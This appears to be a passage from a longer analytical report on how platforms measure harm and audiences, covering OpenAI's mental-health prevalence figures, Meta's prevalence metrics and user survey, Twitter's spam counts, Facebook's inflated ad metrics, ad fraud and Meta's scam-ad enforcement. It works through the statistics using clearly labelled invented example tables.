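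The two figures for suicide are harder to compare because their definitions differ. The share of users covers only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts in general. A user who only hinted at such thoughts would raise the share of messages but not the share of users. Under the wider definition, the share of users must be at least 0.15 percent and may be much higher. Others tend to omit these qualifications when they repeat the 0.15 percent figure. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, for example, gives it as the share of users who “express suicidal intent”.

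The rate also depends on the time window. Suppose 0.15 percent of a stable group of users are in crisis each week. If they were the same people every week, the yearly rate would also be 0.15 percent. If they were different people each week, it would approach 8 percent. The actual yearly rate is somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the weekly rate alone.

OpenAI explained only part of its method. Its staff wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, then looked for such conversations in real traffic. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guides. According to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a team under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample after the release of the GPT-5 model in August. In its post, OpenAI gives no sample size, margin of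 error, or figures for sensitivity or specificity, and doesn't explain whether it corrected the rates for classifier mistakes.

Without that information, the estimates could be off in either direction. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users would produce the whole 0.07 percent for psychosis and mania even if no user had either. If the detector raised no false alarms but caught only half the cases, the true rate would be 0.14 percent. False alarms especially distort rates per user, because they add up over a person's messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and one flag is enough to count the user, it will wrongly count about 0.5 percent of people who send 50 messages a week, which is more than three times OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning.

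OpenAI disclosed much of this. It called the numbers an initial analysis of conversations that are hard to detect, and noted that some people fall into more than one category. It warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods and users changed, and that future measurements might not be comparable with these. In a footnote, it explained that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

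Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and has since left, objected that the company had left out any historical comparison, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. He made the complaint in a New York Times essay, also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wanted regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, to back up such claims. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies will be more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

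That warning partly applies to the post. Its main finding is that the updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. This is a comparison over time, but of the chatbot's answers rather than the number of people in distress. OpenAI also did not publish how often answers in real traffic fell short before or after the update. A 65 percent drop could mean the failure rate fell from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. The post gives absolute scores for deliberately difficult test conversations, where compliance on suicide and self-harm rose from 77 to 91 percent, but OpenAI cautions that error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use.

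On the other hand, a company that cared only about its image would probably not have published a rate that anyone could convert into more than a million people a week. And OpenAI may have had no good earlier figure to publish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI's investigations team had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. It could still have run its new classifier on the older conversations it had kept. By the time it published, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, had sued the company. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that an AI company will measure harm among its paying users before outsiders press it to.

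OpenAI has written about the subject several times since, but neither *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) nor its May update on risks across conversations gave a new rate. The mental health update put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026, so the same 0.15 percent would have meant about 1.35 million people. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026.

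### Meta's prevalence figures and its survey of users

Meta has measured harm on Instagram in two ways that give very different results. According to Meta's *Sharing results*, the figure it publishes is the share of views that are of rule-breaking content. For bullying and harassment on Instagram, Meta reported a share of 0.05 to 0.06 percent in the third quarter of 2021.

That summer, Instagram's well-being team also surveyed its users. CrisisTalk reports that 237,923 people took part in the survey, which Arturo Bejar helped develop, and that the team planned to repeat it every six months. In January 2024, the internal presentation of the results became a court exhibit in New Mexico's case against Meta. Among respondents aged 22 to 26, 31.1 percent said they had seen someone bully another person on Instagram in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 14.4 percent of boys and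 8.6 percent of girls said someone had bullied them. Overall, 51.6 percent of respondents reported at least one bad experience.

More than two dozen state attorneys general suing Meta over harm to young users built part of their case on this contrast. MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025) quotes a filing in which they accused the company of promoting one type of metric “while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view”.

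The two sets of figures conflict much less than they seem to. If a share *q* of views is harmful and a person sees *n* items a week, the chance of seeing at least one harmful item is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

as long as harmful items are spread evenly. With *q* at 0.055 percent, a person who sees about 680 items a week has a 31 percent chance of seeing bullying at least once. That is fewer than a hundred items a day, which is not much scrolling. So a prevalence of 5 or 6 in 10,000 and a survey result of almost one in three could both be accurate even if Meta's moderators and its users agreed perfectly on what bullying is. In practice some people see far more of it than others, so it would take more views than this to reach 31 percent of users.

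Moderators and users don't always agree, and Meta designed the survey to capture more than rule-breaking. Its question about bullying covered insulting people, threatening them and leaving them out, and moderators would presumably not remove many posts for leaving somebody out. Much of the harm also happened in private. Of the respondents who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6 percent said it happened in direct messages or chat. The share of views is a poor measure of that kind of harm, because a single message seen by one person can be the whole offence.

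The total of 51.6 percent needs more caution than the figures for bullying. The survey's 22 topics included seeing too many ads, trouble posting a picture and app crashes, so some people counted in the total had only minor problems. But each person answered questions about only five randomly chosen topics, and the total would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22. The results by age are also less complete, because Meta asked for age last and only 67.5 percent of respondents reached the end. People who had just had a bad experience may have been more willing to answer, or less patient with a survey from Instagram.

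The accounting firm EY examined Meta's prevalence figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded, in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that they were fairly stated on the basis of specified criteria. This is good evidence that Meta calculated the figures as it said it did. It does not settle whether a share of views is the right figure to give a parent who wants to know how likely a child is to encounter bullying this week, a question the survey comes much closer to answering.

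Prevalence per view also falls when people view more harmless content, even if they see the same amount of harmful content. Suppose a teenager sees one bullying post among 1,800 items in a week, a prevalence of 0.056 percent. If Instagram persuades the teenager to watch another 1,800 harmless videos, prevalence falls to 0.028 percent, although the teenager has still seen the bullying post. A rate per user would not fall. Meta earns money by showing ads between those videos, so the extra viewing that raises its income also lowers its measured rate of harm.

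Meta's public reply to the states was general. It answered the charge that Meta neglected young users but did not explain why the company published prevalence and kept the survey to itself. When four of the states took Meta to trial in August 2026, it told the Associated Press, in *States take Meta to trial in California* (2026), that it disputed the allegations, that the evidence would show its commitment to young people and that it had researched in depth the issues that matter most. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) pointed to measures such as default private accounts for younger teenagers and limits on adults who try to message teenagers they don't know. Meta settled with the states later in 2026.

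AI companies could also survey their users. OpenAI and researchers at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in the autumn of 2024 to study the chatbot's effect on emotional well-being, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Such a survey can find people who are lonely, distressed or dependent on a chatbot. It is much less useful for measuring misuse such as scams, because scammers have a strong reason to lie and most of their victims are not the company's users.

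## Bots, inflated audiences and ad fraud

Social media companies sold advertising based on user counts long before AI companies published misuse rates, and lawsuits have since revealed how they produced some of those counts. The most public dispute was about Twitter, which Elon Musk agreed to buy for $44 billion in April 2022. He tried to back out in July after arguing for months that the company misled investors and had far more spam bots than it admitted, according to *What the Twitter Whistleblower Disclosure Means for Elon Musk* (Popli, 2022).

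### Twitter's "fewer than 5%"

Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU), the accounts used on a given day that it could show ads to. To get this figure, Twitter excluded accounts it had already recognised as spam, and its staff then reviewed a random sample of the rest by hand. Techdirt's *Twitter Whistleblowing Report Actually Seems To Confirm Twitter's Legal Argument* puts the sample at 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. The reviewers could see private information, such as users' IP addresses, so outsiders could not repeat the review with the same information.

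Twitter's sample of 100 accounts a day, which Musk ridiculed, was large enough because it added up to about 9,000 accounts a quarter. If reviewers found 450 spam accounts among 9,000 and made no mistakes, the true share would probably lie between 4.5 and 5.5 percent. Reviewers' mistakes matter more than chance. If they recognised only half of the spam accounts they saw, and never mistook a real user for spam, they would report 4 percent when the true share was 8. Twitter admitted in its annual report that the review took “significant judgment” and that the real number could be higher.

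The figure also covered only spam that had slipped past Twitter's earlier checks. The table uses invented numbers to show how much spam such a figure can leave out.

| | Accounts active that day | Spam accounts | Spam share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in mDAU | 200 million | 10 million | 5% |
| Left out of mDAU | 100 million | 60 million | 60% |
| All accounts | 300 million | 70 million | 23% |

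If Twitter's software started detecting 5 million of the 10 million spam accounts in the first row, Twitter would exclude them from mDAU and the published spam share would fall to about 2.6 percent. Spam's share of all accounts would stay at 23 percent until Twitter suspended them. Spam might make up an even larger share of what users see. If each spam account posted five times as often as a normal one, 60 percent of posts would be spam.

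Musk claimed in May 2022 that at least 20 percent of accounts were fake or spam. With the numbers in the table, he and Twitter would both be right, because they were describing different groups of accounts. But his legal case depended on the figure Twitter had given investors, which was about mDAU.

Twitter dismissed Peiter Zatko, a security expert, in January 2022. His long disclosure to the US authorities became public that August and seemed to support Musk. Techdirt, which openly took Twitter's side, replied that Zatko had largely confirmed the company's account. Zatko wrote that Twitter tries to include in mDAU every account that might respond to an ad, keeps out the spam it recognises and has people estimate how much got through. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, had described the same method in May. Zatko called Agrawal's explanation misleading because it answered a different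 question from Musk's, but Techdirt found no claim that the 5 percent figure itself was false.

Zatko concluded that Twitter's executives had reason to keep bots out of mDAU, even though growth in mDAU could earn them bonuses of more than $10 million. Advertisers used mDAU to work out how well their ads performed, so counting bots would make the ads look less effective. An advertiser that makes 1,000 sales among a million real users gets one sale per 1,000. If Twitter adds 250,000 bots to the count, the advertiser sees one sale per 1,250 and may spend its budget elsewhere. This pressure is probably weak when there are few bots, since advertisers could easily mistake a difference of 2 or 3 percent for normal variation in sales.

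Advertisers did not measure their results against accounts outside mDAU, and Zatko wrote that executives had little or no personal incentive to count the bots among those accounts. Early in 2021 he asked the head of site integrity, whose team dealt with spam, how many spam bots Twitter had, and the answer was “we don't really know”. The team said that it didn't know how to measure them, that daily emergencies took up its time, and that senior managers did not want a proper count. An unnamed source told Zatko that managers feared an accurate figure would hurt Twitter's image and valuation if it became public.

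Techdirt answered that if Twitter knew how to count all its spam, it would also know how to delete it. But a company can estimate the share of spam from a sample without finding every spammer. Twitter did this within mDAU, and its reviewers could have sampled another hundred accounts a day from outside it. Techdirt is more convincing when it distrusts the unnamed source and when it points out that bots anywhere on the service eventually drive real users away. Twitter therefore had a reason to remove bots, and it removed hundreds of thousands every day, but it had much less reason to find out how many were left.

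Zatko also recalled an executive admitting to directors in 2021 that Twitter had "intentionally and knowingly deprioritized" the health of the platform to focus on mDAU. Techdirt didn't find this scandalous, since the investment firm Elliott Management had already pushed Twitter to promise 20 percent growth in daily users who see ads. If Techdirt is right, the directors had little reason to be surprised, but the company still neglected the problem it didn't measure.

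The court never ruled on the number of bots, because Musk went through with the purchase in October 2022. A month earlier, Twitter's lawyers had told the judge that two firms working for Musk put the share of false accounts at 5.3 and 11 percent. Both estimates are higher than Twitter's, the first only slightly, and both are well below 20 percent.

Twitter had meanwhile corrected a different mistake in mDAU. Since 2019 it had let people link several accounts and switch between them. When someone used the main account, Twitter had counted all the linked ones as active too. It announced the error in its quarterly results three days after agreeing to the sale. The error had lasted three years and by late 2021 added about 1.9 million users to a total of 217 million, or slightly less than 1 percent. The hand review would not have caught it, because the extra accounts belonged to real people and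 would have passed as genuine. Outsiders could not have found it either, so Twitter deserves some credit for publishing it. The company continued to count a person who actually used two accounts in a day as two users, as its annual report explained.

### Facebook's viewing times and "Potential Reach"

Facebook admitted in September 2016 that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching video ads. It had added up everyone's viewing time but divided the total by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds. If 100 people start a video, 40 leave after one second and 60 watch for ten, the total is 640 seconds. The true average is 6.4 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 10.7.

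If a share *s* of viewers stays for three seconds, this method multiplies the true average by 1/*s*. The advertising group Publicis told its clients that Facebook had estimated the overstatement at 60 to 80 percent, which would mean that about six in ten viewers stayed. Advertisers who sued alleged an overstatement of 150 to 900 percent. An overstatement of 900 percent would mean that nine in ten viewers left within three seconds, which is possible for an ad that people scroll past. Facebook denied that the error had affected what anyone paid, and settled the case in 2019 for $40 million.

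Two months after the first admission, Facebook disclosed several more errors. Most had made its figures look better, but one had caused it to undercount the people who watched a video to the end. A company inventing numbers would be unlikely to make that mistake, so at least some of these errors were probably ordinary bugs. Bugs that improve a company's figures may still last longer, because its staff have less reason to question a good result.

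"Potential Reach" is harder for Facebook (now Meta) to defend, because the company kept a definition that its own employees had challenged. The company shows advertisers this number while they design a campaign. It described the number as an estimate of people, but it was an estimate of accounts. Some accounts belong to businesses, clubs or bots, and some people have several. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Thomas and Forrest, 2024), a federal appeals court noted that there were always more accounts than people.

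Danielle Singer, a business owner, sued over the figure in 2018. MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* reports that her complaint drew on research by the Video Advertising Bureau, which found that in every US state, Facebook's estimate was higher than the population. The bureau represents television companies, which compete with Facebook for advertising, so they had a motive to check the figure. Unusually, they also had public population statistics to check it against.

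Meta and the advertisers suing it disagree widely about the size of the error. Facebook's research in early 2018 found that removing duplicate accounts would lower Potential Reach by 10 percent, according to a court filing described in Los Angeles Times' *Facebook sold ads based on 'wrong data,' manager claimed* (2021). The advertisers' statistician estimates that the inflation averages about 50 percent worldwide and is at least 10 percent for every advertiser, according to *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) by Cohen Milstein, the law firm representing them. Meta's expert called the inflation trivial for targeted campaigns, according to MediaPost's *Meta Seeks To Nix Class-Action Over Inflated Ad Metrics*.

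In mid-2018, the product manager for Potential Reach proposed a more accurate definition. Executives rejected it because the “revenue impact” would be significant, the Los Angeles Times reports. The manager replied that this was “revenue we should have never made given the fact it's based on wrong data”. According to Cohen Milstein, when employees suggested telling advertisers that the number measured accounts, the chief revenue officer objected that a “people-based narrative” was central to what the company sold. Meta also never switched on tools its engineers had built to filter out many fake and duplicate accounts, according to the brief. Carolyn Everson, a senior advertising executive, wrote in an email quoted by Mi3 that if Facebook had overstated the number of real people in some groups, this had certainly affected how advertisers divided their budgets. The advertisers' lawyers chose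 these messages, and Meta has not yet put them in context before a jury.

Nobody pays for Potential Reach, so it could raise Meta's income only indirectly. Suppose an advertiser divides $10,000 between Facebook and a rival in proportion to their reported audiences. If each reaches 10 million people but Facebook reports 12 million, the advertiser gives Facebook $5,455 instead of $5,000, or 9 percent more. Facebook sells its ads by auction, so if all advertisers did the same and the number of ad slots stayed fixed, the price of a view would also rise by about 9 percent. An advertiser who ignored the number would still pay the higher price. The plaintiffs make a similar argument when they claim that 11 million advertisers overpaid by billions of dollars.

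Meta's defence is that Potential Reach is only an estimate and that advertisers pay for views or clicks. Judge Danielle Forrest, who dissented from part of the appeals court's decision, set out the facts that help Meta most. Advertisers can follow a campaign's results in real time and change their spending. Those who want clicks or sales care less about the size of the audience. Meta also worked to remove fake and duplicate accounts, and from March 2019 it counted only accounts it had shown an ad to in the previous 30 days. In June 2020 it added a notice that the estimate depended on how many accounts each person used. These facts limit the damage an inflated figure could do, but they don't explain why Meta kept writing “people” instead of “accounts”.

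The judges were deciding only whether the advertisers could sue together, and they disagreed about what the alleged falsehood was. Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, thought it was the use of accounts in place of people, which was the same for every advertiser. Forrest thought accounts were a fair stand-in for people unless the two numbers differed significantly, and the difference varied by campaign. If Forrest is right, each advertiser has to show how large the error was for its own campaigns, and only Meta has the records for that.

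The case still hasn't reached a jury. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in January 2025, and Judge James Donato set a trial for 14 October. In August, Meta asked him to send most of the advertisers who had bought ads since May 2018 to private arbitration. Donato cancelled the trial date eight days beforehand. The *Order re Arbitration* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) attributes the cancellation to the lapse in federal funding, while Cohen Milstein's *Facebook User Reach Litigation* attributes it to an appeal by Meta. In the same order, Donato refused arbitration because Meta had mentioned the possibility only once in seven years. Meta also appealed that decision, and in the spring of 2026 the appeals court had not set a date for argument. The advertisers' lawyers still list the case as current.

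### How a fake view reaches an invoice

*Invalid traffic* is ad views or clicks with no real customer behind them, such as those made by bots, whereas the views Facebook's advertisers paid for mostly came from real people. One of the best-documented schemes, Methbot, ran from 2014 to 2016. According to US prosecutors, a company run by Aleksandr Zhukov rented more than 1,900 servers and programmed them to browse like people, moving a mouse, scrolling and stopping videos halfway. The servers loaded ads on pages that imitated more than 5,000 real websites, so advertisers thought they were buying space from well-known publishers. A court sentenced Zhukov to ten years in prison in 2021.

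A fake view of this kind takes a few seconds. The bot opens a page with an empty ad space. The page sends a description of the site and the supposed visitor to an ad exchange, an automated marketplace, which requests bids for the space from software acting for advertisers. The winner's ad then loads, and the companies involved each record one view. The advertiser is later billed for real and fake views alike, and the money passes through the companies in between to the owner of the page.

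The table divides up the price of 1,000 fake views. The amounts are invented, but the order of the payments is typical.

| | Part in the sale | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Pays for the views | −$10.00 |
| Agency | Plans the campaign | +$0.50 |
| Buying platform | Places the bids | +$1.50 |
| Ad exchange | Runs the auction | +$1.50 |
| Bot operator | Supplies the visitors | +$1.00 |
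| Owner of the fake site | Sells the space | +$5.50 |

The advertiser is the only party to the sale that loses money. Honest websites also suffer, because the $10 might have gone to them, but they never see the transaction. The agency, the buying platform and the exchange may not know about the fraud, and they earn the same fees as on real views.

An exchange that promises refunds has good reason to look for fraud before it pays a site, but little reason to look afterward. In the example, it receives $8 and passes $6.50 on to the site. If it catches the bots before paying the site, it returns the $8 and loses only its $1.50 fee. If it catches them after paying and can't recover the money, a refund costs it the full $8.

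People who work for the advertiser may not want to know how many views come from bots either. Suppose a manager has a target for the price of 1,000 recorded views. One site charges $10 and a fifth of its views come from bots, while another charges $12 and has none. The first site looks cheaper in the manager's report, but it is the worse buy because it costs $12.50 per 1,000 real views.

Some advertisers can test for fraud themselves by turning the ads off. Kevin Frisch, a former head of marketing at Uber, has said Uber cut $100 million from a yearly budget of $150 million for ads meant to win new riders, and saw almost no change in the number of people installing its app. Much of the waste came from ad networks claiming credit for people who would have installed the app anyway. Uber could tell because it counted the installations itself. A company that advertises to make its brand better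 known has no such count, and would have to rely on the sellers' numbers or on a company that sells ad verification.

### How much fraud advertisers pay for

Estimates of total losses to ad fraud differ by more than a factor of ten. In 2023 the firm Juniper Research estimated that year's losses at $84 billion, or 22 percent of online ad spending. The Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, and the bot-detection firm White Ops had expected advertisers worldwide to lose $5.8 billion in 2019. The market grew quickly between those years, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

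The lower estimate is older but better founded, since White Ops measured traffic in the campaigns of the association's own members. It found that 20 to 35 percent of all ad views over a year were attempts at fraud, but that the industry blocked most of these before anyone paid for them. Counting attempts therefore gives a much larger number than counting payments, which probably explains part of the difference between the estimates. White Ops also covered only bots, while wider definitions include other kinds of deception, such as the false claims of credit that Uber paid for.

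Even the estimate for a single fraud scheme can be very uncertain. White Ops, which exposed Methbot in December 2016, estimated that the scheme was taking in $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors later charged that it had cost businesses more than $7 million over about two years, which is roughly what White Ops thought it made in two days. The prosecutors may have included only payments they could trace, and White Ops had to guess the price of each view. But White Ops also sold protection against bots, so a high estimate was good for its business. Advertisers very probably lose billions of dollars a year to fraud, but nobody has produced a reliable figure.

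### Who can check the count

When a count affects a company's income, it is most likely to be wrong in the company's favour if the people harmed by the error don't pay the company or can't check the count. Twitter had reason to keep bots out of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) because advertisers paid for access to those users and could compare the count with their own sales. Twitter had no reliable figure for the bots outside mDAU. Those bots mainly bothered ordinary users, who paid nothing and couldn't see Twitter's records.

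Paying for ads does not by itself enable advertisers to check a platform's figures. Facebook's advertisers paid, but only Facebook knew how long people had watched or how many accounts were duplicates. Checking must also be worth the trouble. One of the two businesses that now lead the Potential Reach case spent about $379 on ads, so a 10 percent overcharge would have cost it $38. The other spent more than $1 million, and the same overcharge would have cost it over $100,000. Class actions exist partly because losses as small as $38 don't justify individual lawsuits.

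An AI company benefits when its count of misuse is too low. A person who receives a scam message written with a chatbot usually pays the chatbot's maker nothing and cannot see how many such messages it produced. The same is true of most women whose photographs Grok altered. Victims of scam ads on social media are in the same position, since the advertiser who pays is the offender. AI companies have more reason to count accurately when thieves steal a business customer's access key and run up charges for tokens, because that customer can see the charges on its bill and refuse to pay them.

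## Scam advertising and the cost of removing it

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, knew far more about its scam ads than Twitter knew about its bots. Its staff estimated how many scam ads users saw each day and how much money the ads brought in, but Meta published neither number. The news agency Reuters revealed both in articles from November and December 2025 that later won a Pulitzer Prize. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles in full. The underlying documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

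### The 95 percent threshold

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. If the estimate is at least 95 percent, Meta bans the advertiser. If the estimate is lower but still indicates a likely scammer, Meta keeps the advertiser and charges it more. Meta introduced this practice in 2024 and calls it "penalty bids".

The effect depends on how many advertisers fall just below the threshold. The table shows an invented group of 100,000 advertisers, sorted by the software's estimate.

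| Estimated chance of fraud | Advertisers | Scammers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1,000 | 980 |
| 80–95% | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 50–80% | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 20–50% | 6,000 | 2,100 |
| Under 20% | 87,000 | 870 |

With a threshold of 95 percent, the company bans 980 scammers and keeps 7,370. Of those it keeps, 4,400 have scores above 50 percent, so by the company's own estimate they are more likely to be scammers than not. Suppose each advertiser spends $10,000 a year and each scammer takes $30,000 a year from victims. A lower threshold would then have these effects:

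| Threshold | Scammers left | Honest advertisers banned | Victims' yearly losses | Income the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,370 | 20 | $221 million | $10 million |
| 80% | 5,570 | 220 | $167 million | $30 million |
| 50% | 2,970 | 1,620 | $89 million | $70 million |
| 20% | 870 | 5,520 | $26 million | $130 million |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 percent saves victims $54 million, costs the company $20 million and wrongly bans 200 more honest advertisers. Lowering it from 50 to 20 percent saves victims only slightly more, $63 million, but costs the company $60 million and bans another 3,900 honest advertisers. Meta therefore has a fair reason not to ban everyone it suspects. The 95 percent threshold is harder to defend this way, because a company that ignored its own income would choose it only if it thought banning an honest advertiser was 19 times as bad as leaving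 a scammer in place. A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook, but the shop can appeal, whereas people rarely recover money they have sent to a scammer.

Penalty bids reduce harm at a lower cost to the company than bans. Suppose the company charges the 6,000 advertisers with scores from 50 to 95 percent 50 percent more, and they respond by buying 40 percent fewer ads. Its income from them falls from $60 million to $54 million, while their victims' losses fall from $132 million to $79 million. If they bought only 20 percent fewer ads, its income would rise to $72 million. Meta's experience seems closer to the first case. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. As with X's paywall for Grok's images, the penalty reduces the abuse, but the company still earns money from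 what remains. The remaining ads also tend to reach the people most likely to fall for them, because Meta's personalisation shows more scam ads to users who click on one.

Meta was more lenient with advertisers that spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, according to a 2024 document, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. False flags may explain part of this gap, since an honest company that runs 100,000 ads would collect 500 strikes if the software wrongly flagged one ad in 200. But they can't explain the case of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, because Meta found that more than half of that company's ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices instead of banning it, and told Reuters that it later stopped doing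 business with the company.

In 2022 Meta told its staff to focus on scammers who posed as celebrities and major brands, because these scammers risked upsetting advertisers and reducing revenue. This is what a company guided by income would do. However, Meta then laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, so cost cutting also weakened enforcement, even where enforcement protected Meta's income.

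### What the internal figures cover

Press reports and lawsuits often run Meta's estimates together, although they cover different things.

| Internal figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 15 billion a day | Times users saw a "higher risk" scam ad, meaning one with clear signs of fraud |
| About $7 billion a year | Revenue from those ads |
| $3.5 billion every six months | Revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claim to represent a brand or public figure |
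| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | Projected revenue from all ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods |

The $3.5 billion and the $7 billion are probably the same income over different periods. Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, so the clearest scams brought in roughly 4 percent of its revenue, not 10. The 15 billion figure counts views rather than separate ads. Santa Clara County, California, is suing Meta, and its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) puts the company's daily users at 3.56 billion. That is about four scam ads per person per day. Each view earned Meta about an eighth of a cent.

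If the estimates count only violations of Meta's rules, they also miss scams that the rules don't cover. In the autumn of 2024 the police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23 percent broke the company's rules. The rest “violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter”, according to an internal presentation. They included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to be large technology companies.

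Meta studied scam advertising in detail and sorted the results by country and legal risk, which does not fit the prediction that a company will avoid looking for harm that brings in money. But it kept the results to itself, and managers worried about how much income enforcement would cost.

### Weighing fines against income

According to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. That figure included revenue lost when the team blocked harmless ads by mistake. Stone said it came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had treated it almost as one, writing to colleagues that “we have specific revenue guardrails”.

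The $135 million is less than 4 percent of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned from high-risk scam ads in six months. Even if it were a hard limit, Meta could remove a larger share of those ads than that, because it sells ads by auction and another advertiser takes the place of a banned one. If a scammer pays $10 for 1,000 views and the next bidder would pay $8, the ban costs Meta only $2. At that rate, Meta could remove $675 million of scam ads, or about 19 percent of the half-year total, before it lost $135 million.

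The same adjustment matters when Meta compares the lost income with likely fines. As before, a company gains by reporting harm only if *r* + *L* ≤ *p* × *s*. In its documents, Meta treated fines over scam ads as certain and put them at up to $1 billion, so the chance of discovery, *p*, is 1 and the penalty for silence, *s*, is at most $1 billion. The lost income, *L*, is $7 billion for a single year. Even if the authorities waived the penalty after a report, *r*, reporting and removing the ads would cost Meta at least seven times as much as the fines. If other ads replaced 80 percent of the income, *L* would still be $1.4 billion, more than the highest expected fine. They would have to replace about 86 percent before the expected fines alone gave Meta a reason to act.

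A document from November 2024 said that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded “the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads”, and that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Taiwan made *s* much larger in 2024, when it ordered large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's yearly ad sales there included about $342 million from ads that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Fines on 1,900 ads would have equaled that revenue. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

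Taiwan's government later reported a 96 percent fall in investment scam ads. Meta's own tests showed that verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29 percent. The figures measure different things, and Taiwan had also introduced its own system for scanning ads. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's software showed the blocked ads more often. Outside Taiwan, Meta decided against verifying all advertisers. It expected that verification to cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. Japan never required verification. Meta had cleaned up the results of ad searches that regulators there were likely to run.

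Meta's estimate of $1 billion in fines looks low after 2026. A New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over users' data privacy (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026). Meta also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states and several territories (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha, coalition announce largest Big Tech settlement in history*, 2026). Neither case concerned scam ads, but on 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the finding (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026).

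The Commission can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. If removing the ads would cost Meta $7 billion, the maximum fine would change its decision once Meta thought it was 58 percent likely to be fined that much. If removal would cost $1.4 billion, a 12 percent likelihood would be enough.

### A crackdown in China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies spent $18.4 billion in 2024 advertising on them to people abroad. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team that cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. According to a late 2024 document, the team was then asked to pause its work because of an “Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck” (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive).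 Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen again to about 16 percent.

On yearly sales of $18.4 billion, the drop from 19 to 9 percent was worth about $1.8 billion, and the later rise to 16 percent about $1.3 billion. These figures don't account for other ads that would have filled the same slots. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, since scammers learn to avoid each new check. But a lack of tools can't explain the original 19 percent, because the team halved it within six months.

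Stone told Reuters that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said. A document from February 2025 is hard to reconcile with redoubled efforts in China. In it, managers gave up trying to bring Chinese ads to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed only to “maintain the % of global harm”. Stone said Meta did this so that it could focus on the most dangerous harms worldwide. He also said it had again frozen the approval of new Chinese agencies in late 2024, after finding high rates of misconduct among them.

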